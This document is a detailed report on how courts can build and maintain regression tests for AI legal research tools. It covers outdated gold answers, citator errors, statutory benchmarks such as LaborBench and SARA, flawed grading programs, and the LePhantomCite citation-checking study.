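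Conflicts between two panels of the same appeals court are harder. In the Fifth Circuit, the earlier panel's decision binds later panels unless a new statute, the Supreme Court or the full Fifth Circuit changes the law. But the Supreme Court can change the law without mentioning the earlier decision. The Fifth Circuit had upheld the gun ban in *United States v. McGinnis* (2020), and Wilson treated that case as obsolete after *Bruen*. *Bruen* never cited *McGinnis*, so an alert for new decisions citing *McGinnis* would have missed it.

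In the Fifth Circuit, a reversed decision still binds later panels on points that the Supreme Court did not reverse. Perez-Gallan therefore argued that the 2023 *Rahimi* decision still protected people whose orders contained no finding of a threat. Smith rejected the argument because the Supreme Court had rejected the reasoning behind the whole decision. Until then, careful lawyers could have disagreed about the answer, which is a good reason to keep a question out of the settled group.

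One Stanford question asked whether a six-year time limit applied to lawsuits by workers fired in retaliation for reporting fraud against the government. The question came from a Supreme Court case that had found the statute ambiguous. Congress later amended the statute to clarify the time limit, and Lexis+ AI pointed this out and cited the new section. A grader who relied only on the Supreme Court's decision would have marked this good answer wrong.

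A question can meet all four conditions and still change later. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) barred states from placing an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. That rule was binding law for three decades, until the Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). The Stanford researchers asked when the undue burden standard applies. The gold answer is now that it no longer applies under the US Constitution, and that answer is settled too. (State constitutions may set their own tests, so the question should specify federal law.)

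Practical Law's tool nevertheless described the undue burden standard as current law, citing three guides that all discuss the reversal. Lexis+ AI made a similar mistake. It took its description of *Casey* from a case it cited, which no court had overturned and which had a positive signal from Shepard's, the company's own citator. A citator rates the cited case and may not catch an overruled rule described in it. The grading rule for this item should therefore fail any answer that presents undue burden as the current federal standard, whatever source it cites.

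### Keeping an item up to date

A court can start with questions its staff ask and keep those that meet the four conditions. Two lawyers should then answer each question separately, from the sources, and record the authority they relied on. If they disagree, the law may be unsettled or the question badly worded. The Rahimi item has a wording problem because the tool's answer was about buying a gun, while the court decisions were about possessing one.

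The as-of date should change every time someone rechecks the item, even if the answer stays the same.

Next, someone should set a citator alert for the controlling case and follow the docket of any case that could change the answer. Courts without a commercial citator can use CourtListener, Free Law Project's case database, as a partial substitute. It offers citation networks and alerts for cases and searches (Free Law Project, *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise*, 2026).

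Citators make mistakes too. In a 2018 study, the law librarian Paul Hellyer read 357 later references to 73 Ninth Circuit decisions. Shepard's and KeyCite each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative references, according to LawNext (2025). For 85% of the 357 references, three citators disagreed about whether the later court had treated the decision negatively, according to the *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* by Filevine, a competitor of both companies. Hellyer included only references that at least one citator had marked as negative, so the three would disagree less often on a random sample. Because citators can miss a change in the law, a lawyer should also read the most recent decisions on the point for items where a wrong answer could make someone lose their case.

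Before each run, a lawyer should recheck every item that has triggered an alert and every item with an old as-of date. Six months seems a reasonable age limit, or less in fast-changing areas of law. The court should then run the old and new versions of the tool on the same day. Saved answers from an earlier run can mislead, because an answer that was right when the old version gave it may be wrong under current law. If the vendor has already switched off the old version, the court can use saved answers only for questions where the law has not changed.

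When the law changes, the court can correct the gold answer, retire the item or convert it into a question about the change. The Rahimi item could become "Is the Fifth Circuit's 2023 decision in *Rahimi* still good law?" A passing answer would have to say that it was reversed in June 2024 and cite the Supreme Court's decision. Converted items help test updates to the search step because the tool has to find both the old and new decisions. The court should keep the retired wording and its results, marked with the dates they applied, so nobody later mistakes a change in the law for a change in the tool.

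A test question about what a decision held still needs rechecking, even though the holding itself never changes. A tool that accurately described the Fifth Circuit's 2023 holding in Rahimi but left out the reversal would badly mislead a law clerk, so a good grading rule would require the answer to mention the reversal.

### How an outdated item distorts the results

Suppose a court wrote the Rahimi item in March 2024 with "no" (the ban is invalid) as the gold answer and never rechecked it. In 2025 the court compares two versions of its tool. The table assumes that each answer cites a suitable source.

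| Old version | New version | Result with the outdated gold answer | Result with the corrected gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | New failure | New pass |
| Yes | No | New pass | New failure |
| No | No | Both pass | Both fail |
| Yes | Yes | Both fail | Both pass |

Every result is the reverse of what it should be. In the first row, the new version's answer reflects the Supreme Court's decision, and the suite marks it as a regression. A court with 200 test items, four of them out of date in this way, could see four new failures and reject an update that improved the tool. A lawyer who reads each new failure will probably notice the problem, since the new answer cites a decision later than the as-of date.

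The third row is more dangerous because both versions give outdated law and still pass, so nothing prompts anyone to look. Only rechecking the gold answer would reveal the error; reading the new failures is not enough.

### Using software to detect overruled cases

A program that could reliably detect overruled cases would save lawyers much of this work. Early tests used an easy version of the task. In *LegalBench* (2023), a model reads a short excerpt and decides whether it overrules an earlier decision, without having to find the passage in a long opinion or identify the overruled case.

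In 2025, Free Law Project tested AI models on a task closer to a citator's job. Gao's *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report* describes the test, which used about 1,000 Supreme Court citations, including 149 to decisions that the citing opinion overruled. Each model received the citation with the six sentences before and after it. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet had recall above 90%, so it found more than nine in ten of the overruled cases. Only Mistral Large had precision above 80%, so more than four in five of the cases it flagged as overruled had been overruled.

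Those figures would be worse in daily use, because most citations do not overrule anything. If Claude's recall was exactly 90%, it found 134 of the 149 overruled cases. The other scores Gao gives then imply roughly 35 to 50 false alarms among the 850 or so remaining citations, a rate of 4% to 6%. If only 10 of 1,000 citations involved an overruling, the model would find nine of them and raise 40 to 60 false alarms at the same error rates, so only about one alarm in six would be real. A court with a few hundred test items could accept that, since a lawyer can dismiss most false alarms quickly and missed cases are the bigger worry.

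Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of Supreme Court opinions, with a median length of about 17,600 words. They used 236 pairs of overruling and overruled cases and asked two main questions about each pair. In the first, they asked which earlier case or cases the opinion overruled. In the second, they named the earlier case and asked whether the opinion had overruled it, and the correct answer was always yes.

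| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 6% |
| Qwen3 | 2% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% | 12% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on the second question, although it should have been easier. It answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only three times, but wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings. A change in a question's wording can therefore matter as much as a change of model, so a regression suite should keep the wording of its overruling questions fixed.

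The models also did worse on older opinions. GPT-5 named the overruled cases for 82% of the opinions issued since 1954, but for only 35% of the 17 issued from 1810 to 1881. Some answers were incomplete, such as one that named only one of the two cases *Payne v. Tennessee* overruled. Others were impossible, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's answer that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

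Models released since both tests may do considerably better. But both tests used only cases in which the Supreme Court overruled one of its own decisions, and Zhang and colleagues required the Court to have said so explicitly. Neither test would include *Bruen*'s effect on *McGinnis*, or *Lopez*. Free Law Project (2025) has since had people label how later decisions treat earlier ones, with a second round of review, and sorted the negative treatments by severity and by whether the later decision came from the same chain of appeals. Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) set out a plan to launch the finished citator in 2026. For now, a model's warning is a good reason to recheck a gold answer, but answers that draw no warning still need checking.

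### Whether settled questions are too easy

The obvious objection to testing with settled questions is that they are easy. Clerks rarely need help with points everyone agrees on, and a language model may have memorised the famous cases during training.

The first part of this objection is weaker than it looks. In the Stanford test, hallucination rates were high even on general research questions, such as those from practice bar exams. Easy questions are also more useful in a regression suite than in a benchmark. They can't help rank models that all answer them correctly, but if the new version of a tool gets a question wrong that the old version always got right, that is clear evidence of a regression.

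Memorisation is a more serious problem. A model that has memorised *Brown v. Board of Education* can answer a question about the case even when an update has broken the tool's search, so the test item passes and the fault goes undetected. Requiring a citation helps only a little, because the model may have memorised that too.

Models do not seem to have memorised most case law, though. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, 2026) tested 21 models that had no access to a legal database. Even the strongest scored below 7 out of 100 at supplying exact citations, and 20 of the 21 gave misleading answers more than 94% of the time on the tasks that relied most on recall. A tool that correctly answers questions about little-cited cases is therefore probably finding them in its database.

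To find such cases, the Stanford researchers picked documents at random from CourtListener and kept those for which a judge had written a brief summary of the holding. They then reversed the holding and asked the tool for a case that supported the reversed version. A court could use the same summaries to write ordinary questions, with the judge's own words as the starting point for the gold answer. But few later courts discuss an obscure case, so a citator may show little even if the law has changed, and lawyers need to check the rule as well as the case.

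Test writers can also change the facts of a well-known case. In *Lopez*, police detained a driver who said she had no licence and unlawfully searched her purse for identification. Suppose instead that they had lawfully arrested her for possessing drugs and had reason to believe there were more in the car. The search would then be lawful under *Arizona v. Gant*, a 2009 US Supreme Court decision that allows police to search a car after an arrest if they reasonably believe it contains evidence of that crime. A model that only repeats the outcome of *Lopez* will get the changed question wrong.

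The gold answer becomes less certain as more facts change, because no court has decided the exact case that results. It's best to change one fact at a time, and only where another binding decision supplies the new answer. An item does not belong among the settled questions if the two lawyers who check it disagree on the answer.

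## Statutory questions: unemployment insurance law in fifty states

Unemployment insurance pays weekly benefits to people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Federal law sets the outline and each state fills in the details by statute, so a model that applies only the usual rule will give wrong answers for states that depart from it.

### From government tables to test questions

Each year, the US Department of Labor publishes a comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. About half a dozen of its lawyers spend roughly six months preparing the comparison, which has some 200 pages of tables. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned the 86 tables in the 2023 edition into LaborBench, a benchmark of about 3,700 questions and answers. For example, a column showing which states withhold state income tax from benefits at the claimant's request became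 one question per state.

Some of the tables list only exceptions. One gives the definition of "employer" only for states that depart from the federal definition. Hariri and Ho turned it into a yes-or-no question for every state, with "yes" for the states in the table and "no" for the rest. This produces many items quickly, but if the lawyers overlooked a state that departs from the federal definition, its gold answer will incorrectly be "no".

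### How three research tools did

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested three tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench. Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys and the survey feature of Lexis+ AI are commercial products marketed for fifty-state surveys. The third tool, the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), is a research system that some of the team had helped build.

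Most AI research tools gather some relevant documents and summarise them, according to *Frequently Asked Questions*, a page by RegLab, the lab behind STARA. STARA instead works through a state's code provision by provision. It attaches the definitions and cross-references each provision depends on, and a language model then decides whether the provision meets the user's criteria. To save time, a keyword filter first removes provisions that look irrelevant. One question about all fifty states takes about 3.3 hours, or 50 minutes with four tasks running at once.

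Precision and recall in the table below refer to yes answers, and the official tables count as correct.

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes every time | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |

Westlaw AI answered yes 596 times where the official answer was no, compared with 181 times for STARA and 97 for Lexis+ AI. Its answer for Tennessee described a scheme that lets employers lower their tax rate by making voluntary payments within 120 days of the start of the year, but the statute it cited mentions neither the payments nor the deadline.

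Lexis+ AI had the opposite problem and missed about seven in ten of the rules it should have found. One question was which states have a fallback method of counting past wages for claimants who don't qualify under the normal method. The official tables list 38 states. Westlaw AI named 49 and Lexis+ AI named 19.

The accuracy figures make Westlaw AI look better than it was. The tools' error counts imply that the official answer is yes for only about 43% of the questions, not the 50% in the first row. A tool that always answered no would therefore be right about 57% of the time, almost as often as Westlaw AI.

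For each rule, a regression suite should include both questions whose correct answer is yes and questions whose correct answer is no, and score the two groups separately. An update that makes a tool answer yes more often might lead it to find 20 more of the rules that exist but also report 20 more that don't, which would leave overall accuracy unchanged.

The comparison was not entirely fair to Westlaw AI, which accepts only 300 characters per question, while Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000. The researchers had to cut most of the background from Westlaw's questions, including definitions that affect the answer. In one of the two examples printed in their appendix, the shortened version is a different question, about misconduct at earlier jobs instead of drug and alcohol rules. If the researchers used that version, the answers to it should not count against Westlaw.

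The form of the question may matter too, since a tool that answers "yes" too often when asked about one state at a time can still miss most of the provisions when asked for a full list. In an earlier comparison on the project page for *What Is the Law?*, the paper that introduced STARA, Westlaw's survey tool found only 7% of the provisions it should have listed.

### Food-stamp debts in four states

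Sometimes a household receives more in food stamps than it was entitled to and owes the difference. One LaborBench question is whether a state may deduct that debt from a household member's unemployment benefits.

| State | Official answer | STARA's answer | What the statute provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | Yes | Yes | Section 25-11-14 allows the deduction |
| Alaska | No | No | No provision allows it |
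| West Virginia | No | Yes | Section 21A-6-17 allows it, so the official answer is wrong |
| Michigan | No | Yes | Section 421.11 only allows the state to share information with the US Department of Agriculture, so STARA is wrong |

Westlaw AI got Alabama right, though it added references that did not affect the answer. For Alaska it wrongly answered yes and cited four provisions, which cover deductions for child support, arrangements with other states, recovery of overpaid unemployment benefits and the food stamp programme's own debt collection. All four are real and sound relevant, but none allows this deduction.

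Lexis+ AI correctly left Alaska off its list but wrongly left off Alabama too. Because the tool left most states off its lists, the correct omission is only weak evidence that it interpreted Alaska's law correctly.

In the raw results, STARA answered yes for both West Virginia and Michigan, and the gold answer for both was no. Someone had to read the two statutes to find that STARA was right about one state and wrong about the other.

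### Errors in the official tables

Afane and colleagues checked all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives this way. In 135 of them, STARA was right and the Department of Labor's lawyers had missed a provision. STARA made reasoning errors in another 44 and cited the wrong state's law in the last two. Correcting the gold answers raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92% and its precision from 76% to 94%.

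This is the study's most important result for anyone building a suite. Specialist government lawyers had spent months on the tables, yet three-quarters of the apparent false alarms turned out to be errors in the tables. A court that gives two lawyers a few afternoons to write gold answers should expect errors too.

The omissions clustered by topic and by state. Most of those in the largest group concerned when a state may let people keep overpaid benefits. The tables list California as allowing this only in cases of financial hardship. Section 1375 of its code also allows it when the person was not at fault and repayment would be unfair, and for some overpayments caused by an employer. Michigan had nine omissions in 31 questions. A court that finds one wrong gold answer should recheck the same question for other states and other questions for the same state.

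STARA's 92% can't be compared directly with the commercial tools' scores, because only STARA's errors got this full review. On the three question types where the researchers checked every tool's apparent false positives, 7 of STARA's 9 were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI.

Correcting the gold answers could raise or lower the other tools' accuracy. If Lexis+ AI found 29% of the 135 missing provisions, the same share as it found of the rest, it would gain 39 correct answers but lose 96 that had wrongly counted as correct, and its accuracy would fall by three or four percentage points. On the same assumption, Westlaw AI, with its 91% recall, would gain about seven points.

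No one systematically rechecked the questions to which STARA and the tables both answered no. A review limited to disagreements can only turn failures into passes, so even the 92% may be a little too high.

### Settling a dispute between a tool and a gold answer

A court needs a fixed procedure for these disputes, or it will be tempted to settle them in favour of whichever version it prefers. One that would have separated West Virginia from Michigan is:

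1. Save both versions' answers and a copy of every provision they cite.
2. Give the question and the competing answers to a lawyer who did not write the item, without saying which is the gold answer.
3. Have the lawyer read each cited provision and check that it comes from the right state, was in force on the relevant date and does what the answer claims.
4. Have the lawyer search for contrary authority too, since a "no" often comes with no citation to check.
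5. Record the finding and the reason for it, and then act on it as in the table below.

| The lawyer's finding | What the court does |
|---|---|
| The gold answer is right | Keep the failure |
| The tool is right | Correct the gold answer and regrade the saved answers of both versions |
| The question allows either answer | Rewrite it and run both versions again |
| The law is unsettled | Leave the item out of the results and report how many items were left out |

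In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audit nine benchmarks that require models to apply written rules, and they make a similar distinction. Correcting a gold answer or a grading program does not require new answers from the model, but changing the question does, because the old answers were to a different question.

The court should review new passes as well as new failures, because if it reviews only the failures, every correction it makes to the gold answers will favour the update. It should also recheck a random sample of the items that both versions passed. If a sample of 30 contains no errors, up to about 10% of the remaining gold answers could still be wrong, at the 95% confidence level.

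### Questions that allow two answers

Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors resulted partly from unclear questions. For example, STARA was asked how each state calculates benefits, without being told whether to include expired rules. Michigan's code still contains a formula that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000, and Indiana's has one for claims filed before July 2012. STARA reported both formulas and described Indiana's as historical.

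Rules that exist only in regulations cause the opposite error. In Utah, Oregon and Nevada, the rules that let claimants look only for part-time work are in regulations or agency policy. The official tables include such rules, but STARA searched only statutes, so it could not find them. A test item should specify which sources count. For a tool that court staff use to answer real questions, those sources should usually include regulations, because regulations also bind claimants.

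Exceptions and partial rules are harder to deal with. Under a Utah statute, the state can't recover its attorney fees if its own mistake caused an overpayment, but the person must still return the money. Someone skimming the statute could easily record that Utah forgives such overpayments. In California and Washington, the law authorises programmes that would let people start a business while receiving unemployment benefits, but neither state has an active one. Whether these states have such a programme depends on whether the person asking means one that is authorised or one that is operating.

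Vermont's law on extended benefits, the extra weeks of payments for people who have used up their regular benefits, illustrates how to repair a test item. One paragraph of the statute requires a claimant's total wages to be at least 1.5 times the wages from their best quarter, but only for benefit years that began between January 1988 and March 1993. The next paragraph contains the rule that replaced it.

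| | Poor item | Better item |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does Vermont use the 1.5 times high-quarter wages test for extended benefits? | A Vermont claimant's benefit year began on 5 January 2025. Under the state's statutes, what total wages must she have had in the period used to establish that benefit year to qualify for extended benefits? |
| Gold answer | No | More than 40 times her most recent weekly benefit amount |
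| Authority | None given | 21 V.S.A. § 1423(a)(4) |
| Grading rule | Match the yes or no | Pass only if the answer gives the 40-times rule and cites paragraph (a)(4); it may mention the old rule if it explains that the rule has expired |

The better item still needs an as-of date, like any other. It is much harder to pass by luck than the poor version, which a tool that answers no to everything would pass every time.

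### The same question in two query modes

Lexis+ AI lets users survey all the states at once or select up to three. Afane and colleagues tried both modes on 24 questions about whether states exclude certain groups, such as elected officials and members of the National Guard, from unemployment insurance. The answers differed between modes for 12 of the 24 questions, including seven of the eight about the National Guard.

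Accuracy was 66% in the fifty-state mode (16 correct answers) and 83% in the three-state mode (20 correct answers). Because the questions were yes-or-no, every answer that changed between modes went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Eight answers must therefore have improved and four must have got worse. A court that tested the old version in the fifty-state mode and the new version in the three-state mode could see four new failures and eight new passes even if the vendor had changed nothing.

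Some of the twelve changes may have been chance variation between runs, which the study did not measure separately. Either way, the court should record the mode for each item and test both versions of the tool in that mode. It should choose the mode its staff use, or include the item once in each mode if they use both. It should also keep the wording the same, even if an update allows longer questions.

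Westlaw AI gave the same answers in both modes, but only because it answered yes to all 24 questions. Seven of those answers were wrong.

### Items with answers that a program can compute

Some statutory questions have a numerical answer, such as the amount of tax someone owes. A program can calculate the gold answer and produce new versions of the item by changing the numbers. The court can use these versions to replace items in its reserve set that the vendor may have seen.

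The best-known early example is the Statutory Reasoning Assessment (SARA), from *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020). It is based on nine sections of the federal tax code. It has 276 yes-or-no cases, written in pairs so that a provision applies in one case and not the other, and 100 cases that ask for an amount of tax. The researchers also translated the rules and cases into a program that answers every case correctly. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) recounts that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, made clear reasoning errors on SARA.

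A court can use SARA's method but not its answers, because Holzenberger and his co-authors simplified the tax code sections and Congress has since changed some of the originals. A research tool that looked up the current tax code could give the right answer and be marked wrong.

Newer models do much better on SARA, but a new version does not always beat the one before it. In *Reasoners or Translators?*, Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) gave models the statutes and counted only exact amounts as correct. GPT-4o scored 10%, GPT-5.1 scored 82% and its successor, GPT-5.2, scored 73%. GPT-5.2 therefore answered nine fewer of the 96 test cases correctly than GPT-5.1. Nine is the net change, so the number of new failures may have been higher.

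When Kordjamshidi and her colleagues changed the amounts in both the cases and the rules, GPT-5.1's score fell from 82% to 66% and GPT-5.2's from 73% to 62%. Many models could also pick out SARA's original wording from close paraphrases, which suggests they had seen it in training. The scores may have fallen because the altered cases are harder, but a court should still change the numbers in any public test item before using it.

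Full tax returns remain difficult for models. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) tested them on TaxCalcBench, a set of 51 returns written by accountants. With web search, GPT-6 got 66% of the returns entirely right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 64% and Claude Fable 5.1 got 48%. GPT-6 then turned the tax forms and instructions into a program and corrected it against a separate set of returns. That program got every return right. Where the law works like a form, an agency may be safer having a model write a program once, and testing that program, than having the model redo the calculation for every person.

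Computed gold answers can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 pieces of a program written by Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference version and found seven that gave different results. The model was wrong in six of them. In the seventh, the reference program gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 allowance, although the tax instructions specify $200,000.

In another benchmark that Xiao and Cai audited, the reference program skipped an instruction to replace a negative subtotal with zero. One taxpayer had $7,102 of tax and $8,192 of credits, for a subtotal of −$1,090 that should have become zero. Other taxes less payments came to $703, so the taxpayer owed $703. The reference program kept the negative subtotal and calculated a refund of $387. Correcting this step changed 27 of the benchmark's 300 gold answers.

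The grading program needs testing as well. The one LegalBench supplies for SARA deletes decimal points, so it reads $259,487.13 as $25,948,713 and marks it wrong. It would accept $2,594.87, which is a hundred times too small. Fixing this and a related fault with zero amounts raised the scores of three recent models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91, though their answers had not changed. If an update merely made a tool start including cents in its answers, a court using the faulty grader would see dozens of new failures. Before each run, testers should give the grader some answers they know to be right, in several formats, and some they know to be wrong.

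### One day or one dollar from the threshold

Many statutory rules have a threshold, and test items just above and below it can show whether a tool applies the rule exactly. Under the federal unemployment tax, an ordinary business counts as an employer if, in the current or previous year, it had at least one employee on 20 days, each in a different week, or paid at least $1,500 in wages in a calendar quarter. Hariri and Ho tested one model that correctly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days but gave the federal one as 20 weeks, although the two statutes use nearly the same words.

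Suppose a bakery had no employees in 2025 and hired one unrelated helper in 2026, who worked only on Saturdays.

| Saturdays worked in 2026 | Wages in the busiest quarter | Is the bakery an employer under the federal test? |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | $1,499 | No |
| 20 | $1,499 | Yes, because of the 20 days |
| 19 | $1,500 | Yes, because of the wages |

The second and third items each differ from the first by one day or one dollar. A tool that interprets "at least 20" as "more than 20" will fail the second. One that omits the wage test, or treats both tests as required, will fail the third. If an update makes the tool fail only one of these items, the court knows which part of the rule to check.

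A test item about eligibility should use a value right at the threshold, but an item about tax rates should use an income well inside the bracket. In one SARA provision, the tax on an income between $22,100 and $53,500 is $3,315 plus 28% of the amount above $22,100. Below that range the rate is 15%. On an income of $22,101, the correct tax is $3,315.28, and a tool that wrongly applied 15% to the whole income would get $3,315.15. Both round to $3,315. On $40,000, the correct tax is $3,315 + 0.28 × $17,900 = $8,327, while the wrong rate gives $6,000.

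Each branch of a rule also needs its own test item. The 51 returns in TaxCalcBench used 93% of the cells in the tax forms but only 73% of the branches in the program for the 2025 tax year. A tool could get every return right and still be wrong about an exception that none of those taxpayers needed.

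## Checking citations: the LePhantomCite experiment

Reading every cited case takes a lawyer a long time, so a court may want a program or an AI model to check the citations in its regression suite. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well AI models can do this checking. The Princeton researchers planted errors in passages from real briefs and asked models to find them. With search tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84% of the errors, but about six in ten of its alarms were false. (The same paper measures how often eight versions of ChatGPT invent citations, which the next section covers.)

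### Eight steps for checking a citation

A US case citation contains several facts, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are right. One example is *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). The reporter reference, 997 F.2d 762, means that the decision starts on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series. The pincite, 767, is the page that should contain the supporting passage. The parentheses give the court and the year.

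| Step | Data it needs | Can a program decide? | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Extract the citation, any quotation and the statement it supports | The tool's answer | Mostly, though short forms such as "id." are harder | The program overlooks a citation, so nobody checks it |
| 2. Look up the reporter reference | A case database | Yes, if the database has the case | 1 U.S. 200 matches no decision |
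| 3. Match the case name to the reference | The name in the database | Mostly, allowing for abbreviations | "*In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, 995 F.2d 348" leads to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* |
| 4. Check the court and year | The court and date in the database | Yes | The citation names a Pennsylvania state court, but the reference leads to a federal court in New York |
| 5. Check the pincite | The opinion with its official page numbers | Only whether the page belongs to the opinion | A brief cites page 67 for a passage on page 68 |
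| 6. Match the quotation | The full text of the opinion | Mostly, allowing for brackets and omissions | A brief quotes "jurisdiction over all" where the opinion has "jurisdiction of all" |
| 7. Judge whether the passage supports the statement | The passage and its context | No; this takes a lawyer, or a model whose judgment a lawyer has checked | A brief cites a defamation case for a rule that the case never discusses |
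| 8. Check that the case is still good law | A citator and recent decisions | Partly | An answer cites *Casey* for the current federal standard on abortion |

A program can run steps 2 to 4 in seconds, and it makes sense to run them early because nobody can look for a quotation in a case that does not exist. Once the program has identified the case, the court should finish the remaining steps even if one of them fails. For example, a wrong page number is a minor error if the case supports the point on another page.

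Name matching needs to allow for some variation. One brief cited *FOP Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County*, which CourtListener lists under "Fraternal Order of Police". A program that required identical names would reject this correct citation.

Steps 5 and 6 overlap. A program that finds the quoted words in a copy of the opinion with page numbers can also identify their page, so it can check the pincite without anyone having to judge it.

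Quotation and support need separate checks. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a brief in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees. After the defendants complained of fabricated quotations, the other side's lawyers filed a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The revised passages no longer fail step 6, because they contain no quotation to match, but they still fail step 7.

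A suite should save the result of every step for both versions of the research tool. Otherwise, a new version that stops inventing cases but starts citing real ones for things they never held could look like an improvement.

### How the researchers planted the errors

The benchmark, LePhantomCite, has 1,300 excerpts. A thousand come from 245 briefs that lawyers filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements of a case's main holding that language models wrote for an earlier study. Liu and her colleagues checked each one on Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

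| Error | How the researchers made it | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Put random volume and page numbers into a made-up reporter | 133 S. Ct. 1017 became 446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183 | 158 |
| Mismatched case name | Swapped the name or the reference for another real case's | *Cinel v. Connick*, 15 F.3d 1338 became *Boone v. Vinson*, 15 F.3d 1338 | 189 |
| Wrong pincite | Moved the pincite to an earlier page of the same opinion | 830 F.3d at 514 became 830 F.3d at 511 | 177 |
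| Misquotation | Had a model replace one or two words with synonyms | "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions" | 167 |
| Misrepresented content | Had a model change what the case held, and added the wrong holdings from the earlier study | Officials acting under a District of Columbia statute became officials acting under the Eighth Amendment | 416 |

The researchers made the first two kinds of change throughout a brief, so that a checker could not spot the error by comparing it with a correct mention elsewhere. A second expert reviewed 40 of the misrepresented-content labels and agreed with 95%.

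The planted non-existent citations are probably easier to catch than fabrications in real filings, which can look more plausible. A program with a list of genuine reporters could reject "Cal. Rptr. 4th" without searching for the case. In one Pennsylvania case, however, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with the Westlaw number of a different decision. A court that plants its own errors to test a checker should use real reporters and believable page numbers.

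LePhantomCite also has no category for a wrong court, a wrong year or an overruled case, so a high score provides no evidence about steps 4 and 8.

### What the checkers caught

The researchers set aside 390 excerpts for testing. They gave five models access to CourtListener and web search, with up to 30 steps per excerpt. Each model kept a running list of the citations, quotations and holdings it had found and marked each as correct, hallucinated or pending. The researchers also tested Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which ran the company's Opus 4.8 model and had the same kinds of search.

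| Checker | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search tools | 84.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-5 without tools | 58.2% | 36.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 62.8% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 66.9% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search tools | 65.0% | 28.9% |

At these rates, for every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 would find 84 and raise about 120 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20. Finding 21 more errors could justify about 100 more false alarms for a court that is testing an update and has a lawyer to review them. A clerk who screens every incoming brief might prefer Claude Code.

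Recall varied a great deal between types of error:

| Error | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mismatched case name | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Wrong pincite | 52.8% | 18.9% | 50.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 78.6% | 64.3% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 60.3% | 48.9% |

Claude Code did worse than these three on mismatched names, with a recall of 83.8%. When a lookup failed, it often searched for the content of the case instead. This helps to find real cases but does not confirm that the reference belongs to them, which may be why it missed some of the swaps.

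Given the misquotation figures, a court should check quotations with an exact text search rather than a model. A program can do this perfectly if it has the text of the opinion. The model is more useful afterwards, for deciding whether a mismatch is a harmless change of punctuation.

GPT-5 also ran out of steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after repeating a search that had already failed. The median excerpt had two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected had more than 1,000. A court should therefore run a checker on one citation at a time and count any citation the checker didn't reach as unchecked.

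The checkers found more than ten mistakes that the lawyers themselves had made, such as "216 F.3d 659" for 276 F.3d 659 and "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers had assumed that the original briefs contained no such errors, so they had to correct their labels. The tests on unemployment law similarly revealed gaps in the official tables.

**Scores for the same model changed between versions of the paper.** GPT-5 caught 18.2% of the wrong pincites in the May 2026 version and 52.8% in the current one (with a margin of error of about 16 percentage points). Its recall on misquotations rose from 82.6% to 95.2%, while its overall precision fell from about 48%, inferred from the May version's other scores, to 41%. The model's name had not changed, so the differences probably came from the tools, the instructions, the labels or chance. A court that uses an AI checker should record the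 version of the whole setup. It should also use the same setup to check the old and new research tools' answers, or a change in the checker could look like a regression in the tool.

The paper has no results for the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which may well do better. Two other studies from 2026 cover more models, but each tests only part of the procedure.

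### Wrong pages

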